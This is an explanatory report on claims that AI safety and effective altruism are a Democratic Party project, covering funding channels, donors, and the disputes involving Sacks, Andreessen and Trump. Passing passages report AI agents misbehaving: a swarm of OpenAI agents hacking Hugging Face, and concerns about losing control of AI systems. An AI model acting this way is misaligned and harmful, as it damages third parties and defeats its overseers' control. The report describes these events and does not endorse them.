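# The accusation that AI safety is a Democratic Party project

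## What are AI safety and effective altruism, and how does US political money work?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over AI systems and their misuse to kill large numbers of people. A few researchers and wealthy donors were working on it in the 2000s, long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and legislators took an interest. It has since become a partisan subject in the United States. Officials of the second Trump administration and allied technology investors describe AI safety as a project of the Democratic Party and its donors. They say it is full of "doomers", a hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The accusation involves a research field, a philanthropic movement, a company and several kinds of money that US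 law treats very differently, and these are easy to confuse.

### What AI safety advocates ask for

Part of the work is technical. Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and control researchers look for ways to stop a system from doing damage even if alignment fails. The policy work mostly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current capability. Advocates want developers to test these models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, to disclose their safety plans and test results, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted versions of disclosure and incident reporting in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53.

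Limits and pauses are a much bigger request than testing and disclosure. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A person can favour testing and disclosure and still think a pause unworkable, so you can't tell much about someone's view of a slowdown from their support for "AI safety". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown in September 2026, despite loud warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

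The case for government involvement rests on an old argument about markets. Coefficient Giving (2025), one of the largest funders of AI safety, argues that a company which advances AI capabilities usually gets the reward immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne by other people. Economists reason the same way about pollution. The diagnosis isn't partisan, but Democrats are more comfortable than Republicans with the usual remedy, which is to regulate private business.

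The term "AI safety" is often also applied to disputes over bias and content moderation. Researchers on bias study whether an AI system treats groups of people unfairly, for instance when it screens job applicants. Content moderation concerns what a platform or chatbot lets people say or see, and many conservatives regard it as censorship. Neither has much to do with whether a model can help make a pathogen or escape its operators' control, and a model with any political slant could pass every test for those dangers. Some people who work on bias are sharp critics of AI safety. In *Inside effective altruism*, a 2022 MIT Technology Review article, Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. She thought this drew money and attention away from people suffering now.

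The confusion has a basis. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and it also included provisions on discrimination and civil rights. A conservative who disliked those provisions had some reason to see them and the safety rules as a single agenda.

### Effective altruism and its road to AI

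Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes it as both a research field and a practical movement, and bases the project on the claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If that is right, choosing an effective charity matters far more than giving a little extra to a less effective one.

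The movement goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities. Three years later, members of that group and of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, coined the name "effective altruism" when they set up the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. The classic EA donation buys mosquito nets for regions with malaria, because a net costs little and can save a life. The movement applies the same reasoning to careers. Some adherents take a high-paying job to give the salary away, which they call "earning to give", and others look for work where they can do the most good directly.

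Effective altruism, a movement that bought mosquito nets, came to fund AI research partly because of how it compares causes. Coefficient Giving scores a cause on importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money could achieve). AI risk scored well on neglectedness in 2015, when Coefficient Giving began to fund it, because hardly any other large donor was interested.

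The rest of the answer is longtermism, the view that people who do not yet exist count morally and that their number could be enormous. Suppose that a trillion people may live in the future, and that a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶, or a million lives, far more than most mosquito-net programmes could save. But nobody can measure the one-in-a-million figure, and a small change in the guess changes the whole result. Coefficient Giving concedes something close to this, saying that for goals such as reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, it finds formal calculation less illuminating for individual grants and relies more on judgement. The case for AI safety does not need longtermism, however. Someone who cares only about people now alive can reach the same conclusion if they think AI could kill many people within a few decades.

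Forlini writes that many effective altruists also took jobs at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing that AI could do great good but could also destroy humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values.

AI never became effective altruism's only concern. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, found that respondents in 2022 rated global poverty and AI risk highest among causes, with biosecurity close behind. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. These surveys reach people engaged enough to answer a questionnaire; Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that the 2024 findings on causes came from roughly 1,850 people. The movement has still been criticized from the left. In 2022, MIT Technology Review called it "a conservative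 project", arguing that it concentrates decisions in a small set of technocrats.

### Working on AI safety without being an effective altruist

EA and AI safety overlap heavily, but neither contains the other. An engineer may want incident reports on AI for the same reason that aviation has them, without having a view on how to choose a charity. Some AI safety research also predates EA, which drew on early work at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's donors have included the foundation of Peter Thiel, an investor who backed Trump in 2016, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Elon Musk, later an adviser to Trump, has warned about AI for years, and MacAskill has expressed concern that people conflate EA's philosophy with Musk's worldview.

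Many researchers accept grants from EA-aligned funders without sharing their philosophy, so a grant doesn't make its recipient an effective altruist. But Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that a small number of funders with a particular ideology select, knowingly or not, for ideas that match their own. He also said that people learn to use the funders' language to advance. If Kemp is right, counting only declared effective altruists understates the movement's influence on the field.

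### Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Besides AI safety, it has funded malaria vaccine trials, campaigns to build more housing, and efforts to improve conditions on factory farms.

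Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The couple have given away more than $4 billion with Coefficient Giving's help and supply most of the money it directs. Other donors have added more than $300 million, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports went mostly to global health. The AI safety grants therefore probably depend on Good Ventures even more than Coefficient Giving's grants as a whole do.

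Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. It develops and sells the Claude models, and it has supported some regulation of its own industry.

### Four channels of money

Critics of AI safety often add up all the money from the same circle of donors. US law sorts that money into at least four channels, and the channel determines how it may be used.

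**Charitable grants** go to organisations that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, including universities, research institutes and most think tanks. Such a charity may not support or oppose a candidate for office. It may do a limited amount of lobbying (trying to influence legislation), but a private foundation faces tax penalties if it pays for lobbying. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Charities file annual returns that anyone can read. A private foundation's return must list its grants and major donors, but other charities may keep their donors' names from the public.

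**501(c)(4) spending** comes from advocacy groups, which the tax code calls social welfare organisations. They may lobby without limit and may spend money on elections as long as politics is not their primary activity. Their donors get no charitable deduction but can usually stay anonymous, which is why this spending is called "dark money". The group must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what it spends on urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate, but it generally names only the donors who gave for that purpose. Political Law Briefing (2025) notes that such groups have become a force in federal elections and fall outside the limits on contributions to candidates.

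A **super PAC** is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, including money from companies, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors, but when a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the public record may show only the group's name and not the names of the group's own donors.

**Hard money** is what a donor gives directly to a candidate's campaign, and the law restricts it most strictly. Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) puts the limit for an individual at $3,500 per election. Primary and general elections count separately, so an individual may give each candidate up to $7,000 over the two-year cycle. The same person may give up to $44,300 a year to a national party committee. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) with enough donors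 and recipients to qualify as "multicandidate" may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, according to Akin Gump's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025). Companies may not give their own funds to federal candidates. Campaigns report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so journalists can work out how a company's staff donate. A headline about "Anthropic donations" to candidates therefore usually refers to donations by its employees, whereas a payment to a super PAC can come from the company itself.

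A 2022 congressional race in Oregon shows how much the last two channels differ. Carrick Flynn, whom MIT Technology Review described as effective altruism's first political candidate, lost the Democratic primary despite $11 million in support from a committee established by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried could legally have given Flynn's own campaign only a few thousand dollars.

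A total that combines grants for laboratory experiments with spending on television advertisements for candidates cannot show how much anyone spent to help a party. Critics can reply that a charity may shape policy more than an advertisement would, by paying for the think tank that drafts a bill or for a fellowship that places an expert in a congressional office. That is a fair argument about influence over government, but to establish that the money supported the Democratic Party, one would still have to look at whom the experts worked for and which candidates the political money helped.

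### Who held power from 2021 to 2026

Party control matters here because an organisation that works with the government of the day works with whichever party is in office.

| Period | President | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2023 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Democrats from 20 January 2021: 50–50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking ties | Democrats, 222–212 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Democrats: 47 seats plus independents, against 49 Republicans | Republicans, 222–213 |
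| January 2025 to January 2027 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Republicans, 53 seats | Republicans, 220–215 |
| From January 2027 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Democrats, 56 seats including two independents | Democrats, an estimated 259–176 |

The Senate figures up to 2025 come from the U.S. Senate and the House figures from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Party Divisions of the House of Representatives, 1789 to Present*, which counts seats immediately after each election. The last row follows Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (2026).

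ChatGPT appeared about a month before the Democrats lost control of the House, so they never held the White House and both chambers of Congress while AI was a leading political issue. Biden's main AI policy was an executive order, so Trump could cancel it without Congress, and he did on his first day back in office.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026) called the result a decisive rebuke of Republican governance. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported on 1 December that Senate Democrats had chosen Schumer as majority leader. Republicans will run both chambers until the new Congress meets in January 2027. After that, Stevenson explains, Democrats will be able to block nominees and issue subpoenas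 on their own, but most bills will need the votes of four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, if every member votes.

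## Who says AI safety is a Democratic project, and what do they claim?

The word "doomer" predates the accusation that AI safety is a Democratic project. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked "doomers" in a 7,000-word manifesto, whose message Gordon (2023) summarized in the headline *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. The dispute was then mostly about the technology. Over the next three years Andreessen, two White House advisers, the Pentagon and finally the president gradually added claims about the Democratic Party, a group of donors and a company. Some of these claims contradict each other.

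### Andreessen's meetings with the Biden White House

In May 2024 Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz met Biden's officials in Washington to discuss AI. After Trump won the election that November, Andreessen described the meetings on Joe Rogan's podcast. Inside Analysis quotes him as saying the officials' plan was "full government control" over a few large companies.

He told the story again in December 2024 to Bari Weiss of The Free Press, which discloses that he and his wife were small, early investors. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that the meetings were a key reason he endorsed Trump. He said officials told him not to fund AI startups. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, gives his version of their reasoning, which was that AI would be "a game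 of two or three big companies" and the government would "wrap them in a government cocoon", protecting them from competition and dictating what they did.

The evidence for all this is Andreessen's recollection, which varies. In the version TechCrunch reports, he complained of young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". In a later version, which Mind Matters quotes, he said he had met "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core". He may well have met both, but an outburst from a junior aide is much weaker evidence of a plan than a statement from the president's closest advisers. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that Weiss later asked Sam Altman about the story. According to TechCrunch, Altman replied that he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard such a plan.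 Both men have an interest in the matter. Andreessen invests in startups, which would have lost from the arrangement he described, and Altman runs one of the few companies that might have gained.

Even if Andreessen remembered every word correctly, his story is about the Biden administration and big companies. Other people connected it to AI safety groups and their donors.

### Sacks, Clark and "regulatory capture"

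The new administration began by questioning AI companies' commercial motives. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies that ask for regulation may simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which a company or interest group shapes rules to serve itself, for example by raising costs for smaller rivals.

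David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI and crypto czar", Trump's chief adviser on both subjects, applied the idea to Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy, had published an essay describing advanced AI as more like something people grow than something they make, and warning that its developers did not fully understand it. On 14 October 2025 Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that day that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

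Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. California's Senate Bill 53, a disclosure law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, probably triggered the dispute. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. Clark said the company would have preferred a single federal standard and backed the state law because Congress had not produced one. He answered the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that simple rules with thresholds that exempt startups could help the whole industry.

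Sacks's post did not mention Democrats. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, interpreted the post's core claim as being that talk of AI safety is a commercial tactic by one of the main US competitors. He disagreed, judging after years of weighing corporate spin that Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "aren't faking it". This is one journalist's impression of two people, but it is partly shared by Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks Anthropic should not be building AI at all. Shapira said in a debate that the company's employees are genuinely worried, but complained that it profits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve.

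Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, brought party politics into the dispute. He argued that the EA and AI safety lobby had been a natural ally of the left and was now out of power, as Nolan (2025) reported on 21 October in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). His remark is milder than much of what followed, because an ally is a separate group with its own interests, and one that lost influence when its friends lost an election could look for new friends. Amodei did try to find some, replying that he shared Vance's hopes for beneficial AI. But Anthropic's most prominent defender that week was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, which can't have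 helped dispel the impression of a party tie.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks kept up the commercial argument on a podcast that Andreessen Horowitz released on 3 November. The firm advertised the episode as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook" at certain AI companies (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). About a week later, he made the broader claim on X that Americans' distrust of AI was the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it.

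The post drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) summarises her findings. She documents hundreds of organisations that want strict regulation or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to a few donors in the EA movement. She names Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and says that together they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was "by far" the largest source. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no real grassroots.

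The finding that money is concentrated in a few hands is the strongest part of the post. Sacks then made a bigger claim, that this "propaganda money" had changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the two countries differ in many ways besides EA donors' spending, including what people feel free to tell a pollster. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the spending, or compare the United States with other rich countries where these donors spent little. The label "propaganda" also fits poorly because the $1 billion covers attempts to study and reduce the risk, including technical research inside AI companies.

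Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about EA, gave Roytburg another reason to doubt that a donor-funded campaign had manufactured public distrust of AI. He said that most people who fear AI are worried about cheating, bias and jobs, while the donors are mainly worried about something else. If the campaign had created the distrust, more of it should have been about the donors' concerns. Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

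Weiss-Blatt's donors have EA in common, not necessarily a party. Sacks made the connection to Democrats mostly through staff. Basu (2026) notes in *"I am the Hoax Buster"* that the complex Sacks describes includes former Biden officials. In early March 2026, while he was still AI czar, Sacks attacked Anthropic for hiring what he called the "Biden AI team". The administration had just ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. MRC Free Speech America's report on his attack revived Andreessen's story of the 2024 meetings. The combined charge was that Biden's officials had planned to shut out startups and had then gone to work for the company that wanted regulation.

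By 27 March Sacks had left the czar's post to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, on which Andreessen also sits, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. On that day's episode of his podcast, *All-In*, he conceded that Anthropic's motive might be ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, MRC Free Speech America reports. He still called it regulatory capture, because a system in which companies need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips "plays into the hands of the big companies". Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Krishnan, too, was due to leave the White House by the end of June. The two advisers who had developed the theme in 2025 had therefore both given up their White House jobs by the time Trump took it up in September 2026.

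### The "hoax" and the attacks on effective altruism

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to build its successors and an attack that July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with him. Trump answered on 14 September with six posts on Truth Social, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

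ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes Trump as writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He also wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and claimed that only China was happy about it. Elsewhere he called opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

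Basu reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He also likened AI warnings to the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and climate change, which his supporters already regard as Democratic inventions. Politicians' first responses mostly followed party lines, although some Republicans dissented. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to Stan (2026) in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

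Sacks, no longer czar but still an adviser to Trump, told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On *All-In*, he and his co-hosts suggested there was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, to influence the coming elections and counter the threat from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 16 September that Sacks had also suggested that someone "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off that month's alarm.

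The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X that week. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism (EA) and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had been in a long dispute with Anthropic, as condemning EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes in which the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

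The fullest statement of the cultural case came a week later, in a memo that circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The memo says EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". "Shrimp" refers to some effective altruists' concern about the suffering of farmed animals. The memo also discusses abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", and mentions Bankman-Fried. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it lists Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the EA network.

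That overstates the Amodeis' role. Neither of them founded the movement, and both have said that they do not consider themselves effective altruists. But the memo is right that there is a connection. Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety, and Scribner cites reporting by *Time* that found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. The list of cultural offences is weaker evidence because, as Curi and Caputo point out, the memo does not tie those ideas directly to Dario Amodei.

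Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of EA, replied to the Pentagon and the memo in his newsletter in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), he points to the $1.4 billion that donors have directed through GiveWell to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This counters the caricature of a movement obsessed with shrimp, but it might not persuade the memo's author, who objects to putting foreigners first, because most of the people saved would be abroad.

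### Five claims and how to test them

Sacks, Trump and the memo's author usually make several accusations at once. There are at least five, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic donors pay for the movement | Records tracing most of its money to people who give heavily to Democrats | Large sums from Republicans, or from donors who give to neither party |
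| Its people are Democrats | Party registration, donations and past jobs that lean further left than those of similar professionals | A political mix much like that of other researchers and policy staff |
| Biden's policy was its policy | Safety groups' proposals reappearing in Biden's orders; officials from those groups writing them | Major requests that Biden ignored; provisions the groups never sought; Republicans adopting the same measures |
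| Its aims are left-wing | Policy demands that advance other causes of the left; steady support from the left and opposition from the right | Conservatives who want the same rules; opposition on the left |
| Its purpose is party or commercial advantage | Private messages in which advocates doubt the danger or plan around an election or a rival | Advocates who keep their position when it costs their party or company |

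The claim about donors, which a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, discusses, is the easiest to check, but the answer depends on whether one counts dollars or donors. Moskovitz and his wife give so much of the money that their politics almost decide the answer by dollars, though they are only one household among the donors.

The claim about people is hard to test because it needs a fair comparison. Forlini's figure of 70 percent left-leaning describes effective altruists, many of whom do no work on AI, and leaning left is not the same as working for the Democratic Party. Young, highly educated people in California and Washington lean left whatever they work on. To show that AI safety is distinctive, a critic would need to find that its staff are more Democratic than, say, machine-learning researchers with no interest in catastrophic risk.

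Biden's policy is harder to assess, because influence could have run in either direction. Anthropic praised Biden's creation of the AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing AI models, and MRC Free Speech America lists this among the signs of alignment between them. But a company can welcome a policy it had no hand in, so critics need to show who proposed what and when. If officials did intend to protect two or three companies, as Andreessen claims, that plan went well beyond the testing, disclosure and incident reports that most safety advocates were asking for. Critics would have to show that the advocates wanted this protection as well.

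Whether the movement's aims are left-wing depends on whose aims one examines. The memo lists opinions held by some effective altruists, and a person can want safety tests on AI models without sharing those opinions. A more serious version of the argument appeared in July 2026 in an essay that Pirate Wires (2026) republished from the magazine *Compact*. It attacks effective altruism's principle that every sentient being, near or far, has the same moral claim on us, and says this principle would end by "dissolving America in the name of humanity". In December, Atwell (2026) also attacked the movement's ethics, in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* on the conservative site Townhall. Nationalists have reason to object to the movement's universalism, as these writers do, but that does not show that the left has adopted it. In the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) complained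 in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the movement's excesses are far worse than the doomerism Trump decries. Three weeks later, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" when speaking to Curi and Caputo.

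### Why one claim does not prove another

Much of the accusation's force comes from treating these claims as one. Sacks and Trump offer incompatible explanations of why AI companies ask for regulation. Sacks says that rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that would bankrupt Anthropic are unlikely to help it capture the market. The two explanations are partly compatible if light rules help big companies and heavy ones ruin them, but then a critic has to specify which rules a company supports before attributing a motive to it.

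A company that wanted to burden its rivals would not need to side with the Democrats. It would do best to cultivate whoever was in power, and after January 2025 that was the Republicans. Anthropic instead held a position that made it enemies in the White House. This is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, but not proof, since the company may have expected a reputation for safety to win it customers, or the Democrats to return to power before long. The idea that this was one firm's strategy also fit better in October 2025, when Anthropic stood almost alone. By September 2026 Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were also calling for a slowdown. A critic can still argue, roughly as Sacks and his co-hosts suggested, that all the leading companies gain if development slows and open-source rivals can't catch up. But that argument describes a cartel rather than a Democratic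 project, and Musk, who helped pay for Trump's return to office, is unlikely to be acting for the Democrats.

Sacks's concession of March 2026 changes what his charge of regulatory capture means. If capture refers to a rule's effect, Anthropic's sincerity doesn't matter, and the way to test the charge is to compare what a law such as SB 53 costs small and large companies. If it refers to a rule's purpose, evidence about costs isn't enough. "Hoax" and "psyop" are accusations about purpose, because they imply that the people raising the alarm know it is false.

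A movement could have Democratic donors, Democratic staff and influence with a Democratic president and still be sincere. Most gun rights campaigners vote Republican, and hardly anyone concludes that they are only pretending to care about guns.

A donor's politics do not settle whether a risk is real. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people take a danger seriously "isn't an argument against it". But if one funder supports a hundred organisations that all issue the same warning, a listener should not treat them as a hundred independent judgements, and Weiss-Blatt's map is useful for that reason. The map is less relevant to evidence that did not come from those organisations. The attack on Hugging Face became known because OpenAI reported what its own models had done, and it would be just as worrying if Moskovitz had given all his money to Republicans. The same reasoning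 applies to the accusers. Sacks and Andreessen have made their careers investing in technology companies, some of which regulation could hurt. That is a reason to check their claims about AI safety's money and staff, but it does not make those claims false.

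## How much of the money behind AI safety comes from Democratic donors?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple who are among the Democratic Party's largest donors, probably supply between half and 60 percent of the grant money for AI safety. The accusation about money therefore has a solid basis. The other major funders are harder to classify. Two are foreign citizens whom US law bars from giving to American candidates, and another, Elon Musk, was the largest Republican donor of 2024. Critics also publish much larger totals by counting both Democratic donors who have little visible connection with AI safety and charitable grants that have little to do with elections.

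### Moskovitz and Tuna

Before the 2016 campaign, the couple had given federal candidates only about $10,000 in total. That September, Moskovitz pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton defeat Trump, whom he accused of offering a "zero-sum vision", and he later added more. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton* reported that party officials feared he would stop donating once Trump was no longer a threat. He kept donating, and gave more each time Trump was on the ballot.

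| Election cycle | Giving on record | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $26.4 million ($18.5 million from Moskovitz, $7.9 million from Tuna) | Mostly outside groups, including the League of Conservation Voters ($7 million) and Priorities USA ($6 million) |
| 2020 | More than $40 million from Moskovitz | At least $22 million to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Biden |
| 2018 and 2022 together | Roughly $15 million from Moskovitz, by subtraction | Includes $3 million to the progressive group MoveOn in 2018 |
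| 2024 | $50.7 million from Moskovitz | Includes $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris |

InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, took the 2016 figures from FEC records. They are lower than The Forward's $35 million, perhaps because some of the money went to groups that do not report their donors. The Capital Research Center put Moskovitz's giving in 2020 at over $40 million, and his total for Democratic-aligned PACs by 2022 at more than $74 million. The estimate for the two midterm cycles is that total minus his 2016 and 2020 gifts. Fox Business reported the payment to Future Forward in *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025) reproduces a ranking by OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money. Moskovitz came ninth among all donors, and Marc Andreessen came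 tenth, with $42.4 million.

These figures are a minimum. Schleifer (2024) reported in *DustinBucks* that Moskovitz had spent up to $100 million to defeat Trump in 2020, including "dark money" that never appears under a donor's name. That estimate relies on unnamed sources, but it would be surprising if someone who gives this much had used only channels that require disclosure.

Little of the political money from Coefficient Giving's main donors had an obvious connection with AI. In 2016 it went largely to environmental, labour and civil rights groups. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, a year before these donors became important to the Democratic Party.

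By 2024 the two interests had moved closer together. Schleifer describes a meeting at a Fairmont hotel, ostensibly for Moskovitz and Biden to discuss AI safety, where the unspoken question was whether Moskovitz and his wife would give as generously as they had in 2020. Shortly afterwards the couple gave the Biden campaign at least $929,000. (A joint fundraising committee can accept a cheque that large because it divides the money among the candidate and many party committees.) A critic can reasonably suspect that the donations helped Moskovitz get a hearing on AI. That is different from funding AI safety to help Democrats, since he could help them more directly by giving to a super PAC again.

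### Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism until the company collapsed in November 2022. Lawfare reports that the political causes he supported mostly aligned with the Democratic Party. He gave $5.6 million to support Biden in 2020. In 2022 he was the main funder of Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent $24 million in Democratic primaries. The PAC's stated purpose was to prevent pandemics, a favourite cause of effective altruists, and its spending is probably the clearest case of the movement's money entering party politics. But primary spending affects which Democrat wins a nomination and does little to help the party beat Republicans.

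Much of the money that Bankman-Fried's colleagues at FTX donated went to Republicans. Ryan Salame, a co-chief executive, gave nearly $23 million, almost all of it to Republicans, while the engineering director Nishad Singh gave $8 million, according to Blockworks' *List of Democrats, Republicans Staying Silent On FTX Donations Grows*. Roll Call's *FTX leaders' political donations topped $1M weeks before bankruptcy* (2023) counted at least $44.6 million from people linked to FTX for liberal candidates and causes in the 2022 cycle, and at least $23.9 million for Republicans, or about 35 percent of the total.

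The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Bankman-Fried, Political Money, and the Crash of FTX* uses a wider definition and finds more than $89 million since 2019. It argues that the group wanted light regulation of cryptocurrency from any politicians who could provide it. At least 19 members of the House Agriculture Committee, which oversees the futures regulator that FTX preferred, received money, and committees tied to Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, received $3.6 million. This spending is consistent with a business lobbying both parties.

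Bankman-Fried later said that he had given about the same amount to each party and had hidden the Republican half because reporters would object. The claim would help him answer the accusation that he bought influence with Democrats, and outsiders cannot check it. Fox Business' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was also prolific donor to Republicans* puts his disclosed gifts in the midterm cycle at tens of millions of dollars for Democrats and hundreds of thousands for Republicans.

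He helped build the movement, but his money stopped in 2022. FTX's new management then tried to recover political donations that he and other executives had made.

### Funders who are not Democratic donors

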